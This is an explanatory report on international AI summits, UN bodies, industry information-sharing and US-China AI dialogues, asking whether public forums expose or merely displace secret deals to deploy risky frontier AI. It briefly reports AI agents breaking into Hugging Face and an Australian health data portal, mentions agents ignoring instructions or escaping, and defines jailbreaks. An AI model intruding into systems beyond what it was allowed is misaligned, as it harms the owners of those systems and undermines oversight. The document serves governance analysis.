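# International forums and transparency arrangements for frontier AI development

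## What are the forums, and what counts as secret coordination?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Today these systems write software, carry out research tasks and work on computers for long stretches with little supervision. A small number of companies build them. The best-known Western developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and France's Mistral AI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Since 2023 governments have met repeatedly to discuss these systems, often with the companies present, and the meetings have produced public declarations, summaries and reports. The same governments and companies also settle matters in private. It is unclear whether the public meetings reduce this private dealing or only make it less visible, and no published study has tested this directly.

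Most countries have a stake in frontier AI and very little control over it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Yet a developer can sell access to a model over the internet to customers in a hundred countries on the day of release. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can download a copy and nobody can recall it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for international rules partly because national borders do not easily contain access to a model.

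Harm can also come before any release. At a Brookings Institution discussion in July 2026, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant pointed to a recent breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The breach happened while OpenAI was testing prerelease models and reached Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. A risky deployment is therefore the use of an AI system, inside or outside its developer, before anyone has shown that its serious risks are under control. Internal deployment is use inside the developer, whether or not a public release follows.

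A hypothetical case helps distinguish the terms. Firm A works in Country A and Firm B in Country B. Each has an AI agent that finds and exploits software flaws, and each needs four more months to finish testing whether its agent stays within its instructions. Neither firm wants to be second, and neither wants to take the blame alone if something goes wrong. Both governments want the agents for their own networks. The firms and governments therefore agree privately that both agents will go into use on 1 March, before the tests are finished, that neither government will raise the matter in public, and that each firm will warn the other within a day if its agent does something dangerous.

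### The forums

A public forum is a recurring meeting of several governments, often with companies, whose existence, membership and results are public. There are many of these, partly because the idea of a single one failed early. In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. By March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the search for one institution had faded and a "regime complex" was taking its place, a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge of the rest. This lets small groups move faster than 193 states could. It also lets a government that dislikes one body turn to another, which political scientists call forum shopping. Countries A and B would have half a dozen forums where they could discuss their agents, though they could also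 avoid the subject in all of them.

The AI summits are the best known of these meetings. The Swiss Federal Council lists the first three as Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025), and New Delhi followed in February 2026. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including China, agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science. Delegations from more than 100 countries attended the New Delhi summit, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments, international organisations, academics, companies and civil society groups will take part in the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028.

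Each host sets its own agenda, and the summits' names have changed to reflect this. The Bletchley Park meeting was an "AI Safety Summit", the Paris one an "AI Action Summit", and the New Delhi one an "AI Impact Summit". The summits' declarations are not legally binding. A government can attend but refuse to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris.

The United Nations has two bodies for AI, both established by the General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose their conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their task is to synthesise existing research, and they produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".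 The resolution gives them no power to inspect a company or demand its records, so they would learn of the 1 March deal only after somebody else had uncovered it.

The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and any government or interested organisation can take part. The United Nations promises "open, transparent and inclusive discussions" on its website, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Accounts of the turnout differ. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, but co-chair Rein Tammsaar counted representatives of 170 countries among more than 4,000 participants (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

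The Dialogue's output is a summary that its two co-chairs write, so governments have no text to negotiate or sign. The co-chairs of the second session, due in New York in May 2027, must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, and after that the UN General Assembly will decide whether the Dialogue continues. The Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote, which may help to explain how little it requires of anyone. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, as saying on a Geneva stage that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible".

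The resolution limits the panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI, which matters a good deal for secret dealing. If the defence ministries of Countries A and B took delivery of the agents, that use would fall outside both bodies' mandates, even if the software were identical to a commercial product. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made much the same complaint in his opening remarks, pointing out that armies already use the same models and chips.

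A smaller UN-linked group, the AI for Good Global Commission, held its first meeting two days after the Dialogue opened. Its approximately 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. It works on internet access and trust in AI but does not write rules. Stokel-Walker reports that civil society groups have no place on it and that some of them protested in an open letter. The commission is relevant here because it gives presidents and company heads an ongoing reason to meet.

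The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, works through a written scheme as well as meetings. In 2023 it issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, named after the "Hiroshima process" that produced it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting framework alongside the code, in which participating developers answer a common set of questions about how they handle risk and the OECD publishes the answers. Both the code and the framework are voluntary. An update to the framework appeared in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from the G7 summit at Évian in June did not refer to it, although AI executives had joined the leaders there for a working lunch. What a developer submits is a declaration, a party's own statement of what it has, does or plans, in an agreed format. Verification goes further than this, because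 it means checking a declaration or a promise against evidence that the declaring party does not control.

AI security institutes come closer to verification than anything else on the list. An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems; several countries call theirs a safety institute. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit a wider group of governments agreed to link theirs in a network. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. Britain coordinates the network, which has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. Members run joint testing exercises and compare methods, but the network can't give orders to anyone. Some members have legal powers at home. The EU's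 AI Office, for example, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. In the United States, access to unreleased models depends on agreements with the companies, so Firm A could withhold an agent it didn't want tested.

Two-country dialogues, by contrast, mostly run as closed channels, which are standing lines of communication between officials whose contents only the participants see. Each government decides separately what to tell the public, and talking commits neither side to anything unless they sign an agreement. In September 2026 the United States and China held a dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks, the first under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper. The US Treasury Secretary said in a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI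 Dialogue* (2026) that the two countries are also setting up a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. A warning line like this is a confidence-building measure, a step such as a notification or a visit that is meant to reduce mistrust without limiting what a party may possess.

### Who coordinates, and what they hide

Secret coordination is an arrangement between developers, between governments, or between the two, whose existence or terms the parties hide from those it affects. The definition excludes a firm that secretly cuts its tests short on its own, because it has no partner. It also excludes firms that are racing, where each cuts its tests because it sees the other hurrying, because they have no arrangement. Either situation could lead to the same risky deployment as a secret deal, so a forum that stopped every such deal would still leave much of the danger in place.

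The 1 March deal contains several agreements, which differ in who is left to investigate them. The firms have fixed a common date and promised to warn each other. Their own governments could investigate that, through competition authorities or security institutes, if they wanted to. Each firm has also promised its agent to the state, and the state has promised to keep quiet. This makes the usual investigator a party to the deal, so only parliaments, courts, journalists and other countries are left to investigate. Finally, governments A and B have agreed not to embarrass each other, which gives even a foreign rival with good intelligence a reason to keep quiet. A forum at which ministers question companies might do something about a pact between firms, but it would do little about one that the ministers had joined.

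The parties can hide that an arrangement exists, admit that it exists but hide its terms, or publish the terms but hide whether anyone keeps to them.

Suppose a newspaper reports that the four met and reached "an understanding on AI agents". The deal's existence is now public, but the date and the missing tests are still secret. Partial disclosure like this is common in diplomacy. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Chinese account of the talks mentioned a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that Washington had not yet put out its own account. Readers knew the leaders had promised something but not what. An American executive order of June 2026 is also partly secret. It openly sets up a process for designating certain frontier models, but the process itself is classified.

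Now suppose the four respond to the newspaper by publishing their terms, adding that both agents will go into use "after appropriate testing", and then skip the tests anyway. The whole deal is now public except for the fact that the tests were skipped. This is probably the hardest kind of concealment for a meeting to deal with, because a minister can announce a promise there but can't see whether a company's engineers have kept it. Developers already publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for what dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Participants in the Brookings discussion complained that beyond these frameworks and model cards (short public descriptions of a model and its test results), outsiders see little of what the companies do internally to reduce risk.

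### Coordination to deploy and coordination to hold back

Secret coordination is often not a bad thing, though the example so far has made it look like one. Developers might agree privately to delay a dangerous system. One might tell a rival about a flaw that affects both their models. Governments might warn each other about an AI system that is out of control. All of this counts as secret coordination under the definition if those affected do not know about it, and there are good reasons to keep some of it private for a time. A public description of an unrepaired flaw shows attackers how to exploit it. Competing firms that agree to slow down may worry about competition law, and a government that warns a rival has to admit that something went wrong.

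A forum may affect these dealings in opposite ways. Publicity should deter parties from a risky deployment, since they lose if outsiders see it. But it may also deter a firm from reporting its own failure, since the firm stands to lose too. The effect on an agreement to slow down is harder to predict. The parties may want privacy while they negotiate, but afterwards openness helps each of them see that the others have slowed.

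The 1 March deal contains both kinds of coordination, because the four firms' promise to warn each other within a day is the one sensible thing they agreed on. If a forum scared them into abandoning the whole deal, they would drop that promise too, and if they then deployed separately, each would have lost its best source of early warning. Some participants at the Brookings discussion suggested separating what developers should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. Under such a rule, the public could learn about the missing tests, while the details of a flaw would go to people able to fix it.

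### Exposure or displacement

People who favour public forums expect them to expose secret deals and so deter them. Suppose Country A's minister tells the Geneva summit that no agent will go into use there before its tests are complete. Once that promise is on record, other governments can ask about it at the next meeting, journalists can check it, and an engineer at Firm A who knows that the tests are unfinished also knows that somebody has broken it. A leak would harm the four far more than before, so they may decide the deal is not worth it and finish the tests.

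Sceptics expect displacement, meaning that opening one setting to view moves the dealings in it to another that nobody is watching. The four needed only a private room to make their deal, and a summit offers plenty of those, with ministers and executives already in the city. On this view, the minister gives a vaguer speech, the officials settle the date over dinner or alongside a trade negotiation, and the deal goes ahead with a thinner public record. The forum might even make things worse by reassuring everyone outside the deal.

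Both expectations could be right about different parts of the same deal. Two firms with nervous lawyers might drop their pact at the first sign of attention, while two governments long used to secrecy might move their talks elsewhere. It is also hard to tell deterrence from displacement by looking at AI alone. If outsiders learn of fewer secret deals after a forum begins, there may be fewer deals, or the parties may be hiding them better. Telling which is true requires cases in which somebody later opened the private record and could compare it with the public one.

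## What do AI developers and governments already arrange in private?

Most of the private arrangements that outsiders know about concern warnings, testing or restraint, and none is known to contain anything like the 1 March deal. But much of an arrangement usually stays hidden even after the parties announce it, and details that emerge later tend to come from participants who chose to talk.

### Developers with each other

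The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information about frontier AI. *FMF Information Sharing*, a page on its website, lists what the agreement covers. Firms can tell each other about vulnerabilities, such as a "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) or training data that somebody has tampered with. They can also share information about threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including technical clues about the attackers. The agreement also covers "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

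The page summarises the agreement but does not reproduce its text. Readers can't tell from it whether a firm must report a problem, how soon it must do so, what the other firms must do when they hear of one, or whether they may pass the warning on to a government. The Forum's mandate includes sharing information with government and civil society, but only its member firms signed the 2025 agreement.

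If Firm A and Firm B were both members, Firm A could use this agreement to tell Firm B that Firm A's agent had ignored instructions during a test. That would be useful, and it is close to the one sensible promise in the 1 March deal. But news of a dangerous capability in an unreleased model is also commercially valuable, because Firm B learns what its rival has built and roughly how far along it is. Engineers who already talk every week about flaws could start to discuss release dates too, and nobody outside would notice. There is no sign that this has happened at the Forum, but publishing three categories doesn't let anyone rule it out.

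In an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and that Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged to match it. Each company can bring in evaluators on its own, but slowing down requires coordination because a firm that does so alone mostly gives its rivals time to catch up. So although Amodei's proposal is public, the talks needed to carry it out would probably begin in private between competing companies.

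Those talks could break competition law. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union does much the same. If Firm A and Firm B agree to hold back their agents until September, customers wait longer and lose the benefits of competition between them. A competition authority could see this as an agreement to limit output, as cartels do. Even if the firms sign nothing, a court can infer an agreement from their meetings and later behaviour. In the United States, executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

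Good intentions may not do much to protect competitors from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a professional body's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and competitors may not decide otherwise among themselves. A lawyer at Firm A would worry that "we both slowed down because racing is dangerous" sounds similar. European law is more permissive, since Article 101(3) allows an agreement whose benefits reach consumers, provided that its restrictions are indispensable and it does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. An agreement among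 all the leading developers might have difficulty meeting the last condition.

Not all discussion of safety carries this risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns, and in 2015 Congress passed a law that exempted some of it from antitrust law. The Forum's exchanges about jailbreaks and attackers closely resemble this kind of sharing. The Forum's agreement suggests that company lawyers will accept some exchange of safety information. They are likely to resist any discussion of when a model will come out or whether to build it, which coordination on pace requires.

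Governments and firms could avoid the antitrust problem in several ways. Authorities could issue guidance for AI safety, as they did for cyber threats in 2014. A group of firms could describe its plan to the US Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter", in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department publishes these requests and its answers, so the firms would have to disclose their plan to outsiders. Legislators could also pass an exemption from antitrust law. A government could also order every developer to pause under set conditions, so that the firms would not need to agree among themselves.

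*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. They can resume once adequate safety measures are in place. In the loosest version, participation is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In others, the developers sign an agreement, share a single auditor, or face a legal duty to test and pause. Alaga and Schuett find the idea promising but identify competition law as one of the main obstacles.

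But an exemption that covered any talks the firms described as being about safety could shield their part of the 1 March deal from competition authorities. It could also let the largest developers agree on a comfortable pace that keeps smaller ones out. A narrower exemption, limited to delaying specified dangerous systems and conditional on the firms publishing the terms they agree, would avoid some of these problems while still letting them negotiate in private.

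### Developers with governments

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that "like-minded governments and AI companies" had reached "a landmark agreement" on testing. He said they would work together to test the safety of new models before release. The companies involved, according to news reports, were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its DeepMind laboratory, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The British government was more cautious in its press release, writing that governments and companies "recognised" that both had a crucial role in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment.

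The speech and the press release describe the arrangement slightly differently. A company that has agreed to let a government test its models before release breaks its word if it releases one without allowing the test, but recognising that governments have a role in testing commits a company to almost nothing. Nobody published an agreement that would show which description was right.

This began to matter in 2024, when journalists reported that some of the companies had released models without first giving Britain's new institute access to them. Critics accused the companies of breaking their promise. The companies may have made a spoken commitment at the summit and then ignored it. Their responses to reporters support this explanation, since they did not deny agreeing to something of the kind. Or the officials and executives may never have settled any details, so there was nothing specific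 to break. Either way, the lack of a written agreement protected the companies, because critics who accused them of violating its spirit couldn't point to a clause they had broken.

This may hardly have been an agreement at all. A vague announcement can suit everyone present, since the politician gets a result and the companies keep their freedom. But it leaves the public in much the same position as a secret agreement would, and perhaps a worse one, since people might have believed that governments were testing models when they weren't.

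The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much easier to examine because the White House released the text, and in this respect it is a clear improvement on Bletchley. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for all AI.) Donald Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies are to maintain internal controls, bring in an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the matter.

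The agreement is voluntary, however, and NDTV Profit (2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* that it is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its terms are public, but it is unclear whether the companies keep to them. An external auditor could find that Firm A had skipped its tests, but if the auditor reported only to Firm A's board, the other signatories and the public would not find out. Britain's institute could at least have told people that it had not received a model, but an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement may not be free to do even that.

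Some dealings between developers and the American government are deliberately kept secret, including the classified process for designating frontier models under the executive order of June 2026. One ordinary reason is that officials who want to know whether a model can break into power stations may have to describe weaknesses in real power stations to the people who test it. But the government may also want to use that capability itself, which would give the office that receives the test results an interest in seeing the model deployed. An outsider can't tell from the existence of a classified process whether officials are slowing down a dangerous model or are eager to use it.

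### The United States and China

The United States and China have been trying to set up a private channel on AI for about three years. In late 2023, Xi Jinping and the Biden administration agreed at talks in Woodside, California, to start a dialogue between their governments. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. Chinese state radio described the exchanges as "in-depth, professional and constructive", according to *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. The Chinese account also mentioned Beijing's objection to American restrictions on China's AI sector.

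Two years later, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, the American rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis attributes this partly to who attended. The Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. The Chinese account available in 2024 showed that export controls came up, but not that they had taken over the meeting. Even in private, the two sides did not discuss the dangers frankly and mostly talked past each other.

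They did reach an agreement in Peru that November, but accounts of it differ. The Los Angeles Times describes an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026), a collection of essays by Chinese researchers, describes a consensus that nuclear weapons must always remain under human control. The first version would forbid a program that sorts radar signals for a missile-warning officer, if such a program counts as part of command and control, while the second would allow it as long as a person decides whether to fire. Sun, who wrote the relevant essay, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, which suggests that at least some Chinese experts do not read the accord as one.

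Unofficial talks went on throughout. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds since October 2019, in what diplomats call a "Track 2" dialogue, where scholars and former officials can suggest ideas without committing their governments. In her essay in the same collection, Xiao writes that such dialogues between the two countries have "continued quietly" and cover cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI. The talks aren't very secret. The Tsinghua and Brookings groups have published reports, including some on terminology, but an agreed glossary doesn't show which proposals the experts took back to their ministries.

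Donald Trump's officials showed little interest in official talks at first. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged them to continue the dialogue. The newspaper reported that by May 2026, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, had changed minds in Washington and Beijing. Officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing that month.

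After the visit, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced it, although Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* treated Guo's words as confirmation of what Bessent had already said. In July, Quartz relayed a Reuters report that the talks would take place in September, citing five people who asked to remain anonymous because the plans were not public.

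The September talks took place in Manhattan, as part of wider trade negotiations. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, added that the two sides had kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Chinese state radio had used almost the same words about Geneva, so the phrase is weak evidence of how a meeting went.

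Within a week Xi was in Washington and both governments announced results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements, which are very similar. In both, the governments establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and agree to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council said it would occur in November, as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

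The two governments disagreed about what to call the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed on "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* took as neither a confirmation nor a denial, and Chinese statements kept using "AI". The disagreement is trivial, but outsiders could see it only because both governments published an account. If the two had differed over what they must report to each other, and neither had published anything about it, nobody else would have known.

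### Is the incident channel working?

VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that, in mid-November 2026, the US-China alert mechanism was not yet operational and the two countries still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. On 10 November, Bessent had said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two governments had agreed to establish a direct channel.

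Neither government has published a threshold for using the channel or a list of contacts. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

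In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and one of them breached an Australian government health data portal. If the target had been a Chinese website, the incident would have met Triolo's threshold immediately. Under Chan's threshold, officials would first have had to find out how much damage the agents had done, and by then the Chinese government might have decided for itself who had sent them.

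Triolo also pointed out that each government would need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Washington can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent if the company hasn't reported it. He suggested that technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety bodies, could run the channel. Without these rules and staff, senior officials on a hotline would know too little about an incident to inform each other.

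It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the date as the 27th and described online and in-person preparations. Public reporting up to 26 November gives no outcome. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article of 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That is closer to the problem of risky deployment than an incident channel, which is used only after something has gone wrong.

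### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The following day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on limits to the military use of AI, but VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. At a separate meeting that day with Vladimir Putin, Trump and Xi did make a written commitment, signing up to a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026).

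Bessent described the agreement in more than one way in the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he also said no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, the last version permits it because a human launched the operation. The first version may forbid it, since choosing a target is surely a military decision. Bessent was answering questions on television and probably wasn't trying to give precise treaty wording, but there is no text to show which version the leaders meant.

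The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua's report doesn't mention military operations, and it presents the idea as Xi's proposal rather than something both men had accepted. The report is consistent with Bessent's version, but a Chinese official could later deny that any military limit existed without contradicting the report. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

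It is also unclear what Trump and Xi said to each other about regulating AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News they both want regulations, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He may have meant that each country should write its own rules, or he may be saying different things to different audiences.

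The understanding may still have some value. If a Chinese commander later gave an AI system control of an attack, an American president could remind Xi of what he had said in Shenzhen, and Bessent's interview would at least make it awkward for the United States to do the same. But other countries have little to hold either leader to, because the agreement, much like the testing agreement at Bletchley Park, has a named subject but no settled wording.

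### Reasons for privacy and its cost

Private arrangements have advantages, including speed in an emergency. Suppose an AI agent from a company in Country A gets into the computers of a power company in Country B. Officials there see the intrusion but can't tell whether it is an accident or an attack. In her essay in Xiao and colleagues, Xiao worries that governments may mistake a technical failure for hostile intent. A quick call from Country A could prevent a disaster, and the caller should not have to wait for a press office to approve the wording.

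The call also has to contain details to be useful. Country A would need to explain how the agent got in, and the flaw it describes may not be fixed yet. Country B might have to reveal how it detected the intrusion, which it won't want every other government to know. Triolo told VOA that whether an incident channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

The argument that privacy encourages candour is weaker but still reasonable, since a minister may hesitate to admit a failure at home if newspapers will report it the same day. Researchers studying closed bargaining have examined this effect in other settings. However, the Geneva talks show that people can meet in private and still say nothing useful.

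Because these calls are private, outsiders can't tell whether governments are warning each other or making a deal. In the 1 March example, officials of Countries A and B speak by phone in February. They may be discussing an agent that has escaped or agreeing to overlook the unfinished tests. Either way, they use the same line, and probably the same people make the call. If a journalist finds out about the call, both governments can truthfully say that they have a channel for discussing AI safety.

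In the US-China talks, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead both the AI dialogue and the trade negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis warns against a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax its controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. The two men could make such a deal without writing it down, and the public would see only a looser chip rule and a friendly statement about AI. Some evidence suggests they haven't. They reportedly kept chip controls out of the September AI talks, and the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips in November, in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. But outsiders have to infer this from each government's other actions.

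Much of this harm falls on other countries. Australia was the victim of one of the year's incidents, but a line between Washington and Beijing would not include it. If an American agent got into both Chinese and Australian systems, Beijing might hear about it within an hour, while Canberra might have to wait for a press release. Arrangements among friendly governments can also exclude other countries. In November the United States and nine partners, including Australia, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to VOA, China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "closed, exclusive groupings". The State Department had published the declaration's text, however, so China could at least read it.

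### Has anyone secretly agreed to deploy a risky system?

There is no known documented case of developers or governments secretly agreeing to deploy a risky AI system together. The closest arrangements are the classified dealings between American agencies and developers, and there is no public evidence that these include a decision to skip safety tests.

This absence is only weak evidence that no such agreement exists. Its strength depends on how likely a secret deal is to have come to light by now. For illustration, if that chance is 90%, someone who initially saw a 10% chance that a deal existed should lower their estimate to about 1% after hearing nothing. If the chance of discovery is only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 8%. Nobody knows the actual chance of discovery, and it could be quite low for an agreement made a few months ago between a handful of people.

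The arrangements that came to light are also a poor sample of private arrangements. Bessent revealed the Shenzhen understanding because he wanted to count it among the achievements of Trump's trip. The people who described the Geneva talks were explaining why an honest attempt had failed. The officials who told Reuters about the September dialogue were disclosing a meeting that both governments had already agreed to hold. Someone who had helped arrange the early release of two untested agents would have far less reason to talk, and might be admitting to a crime by doing so.

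However, firms may rarely need a deal like this, because competition can lead them to deploy untested systems without one, and an agreement adds legal risk and witnesses. A deal becomes attractive mainly when each firm is afraid to go first, or when a government wants the system badly enough to promise to keep quiet.

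## What have AI summits and UN meetings led anyone to disclose?

There is no public record of an AI summit or UN meeting exposing a secret arrangement to deploy a risky system. The meetings have mostly led companies to publish their rules and describe their procedures. They have also helped create government institutes, which sometimes publish test results. A disclosure counts as a forum's result only if the information would otherwise have stayed private. This excludes speeches that repeat a company's website and disclosures that a law or a newspaper would have forced anyway, though it is often hard to tell whether one would have.

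The kind of information disclosed also matters. Suppose that in the year before the 1 March deal, Firm A publishes its rules for testing agents, fills in a questionnaire about them and lets a government institute examine one of its older models. Outsiders would then know a good deal about Firm A, but not that it hadn't finished testing the new agent.

### How the agenda changed

The Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 focused on the most capable models and the worst things they might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. A few days before it opened, several leading companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published their safety policies at the British government's request. Some of the material was already on their websites, but the government had given them a common list of topics, so outsiders could compare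 the answers and see which companies had skipped a topic. The disclosure was modest but real, and the summit probably caused it.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusion. Companies also made their most specific promise at any of the summits so far. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the host had shifted its focus to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The Seoul promise was due that week, but the Paris declaration did not list which companies had kept it.

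The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was mainly about development and access to the technology. A group of developers there promised to share aggregated statistics on how people use AI and to improve their testing in more languages. This information is useful, especially to a government trying to work out how AI will affect its labour market, but it is little help in judging whether a new model is dangerous.

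In just over two years, summits went from asking companies to disclose safety policies and limits on risk to asking for usage statistics. The change was understandable, since most countries don't build frontier models and their governments may care more about getting access to AI than about a laboratory's test results. But because each host chooses the subject, a company that finds one summit's questions awkward can reasonably hope that the next host will ask about something else.

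### The Seoul commitments

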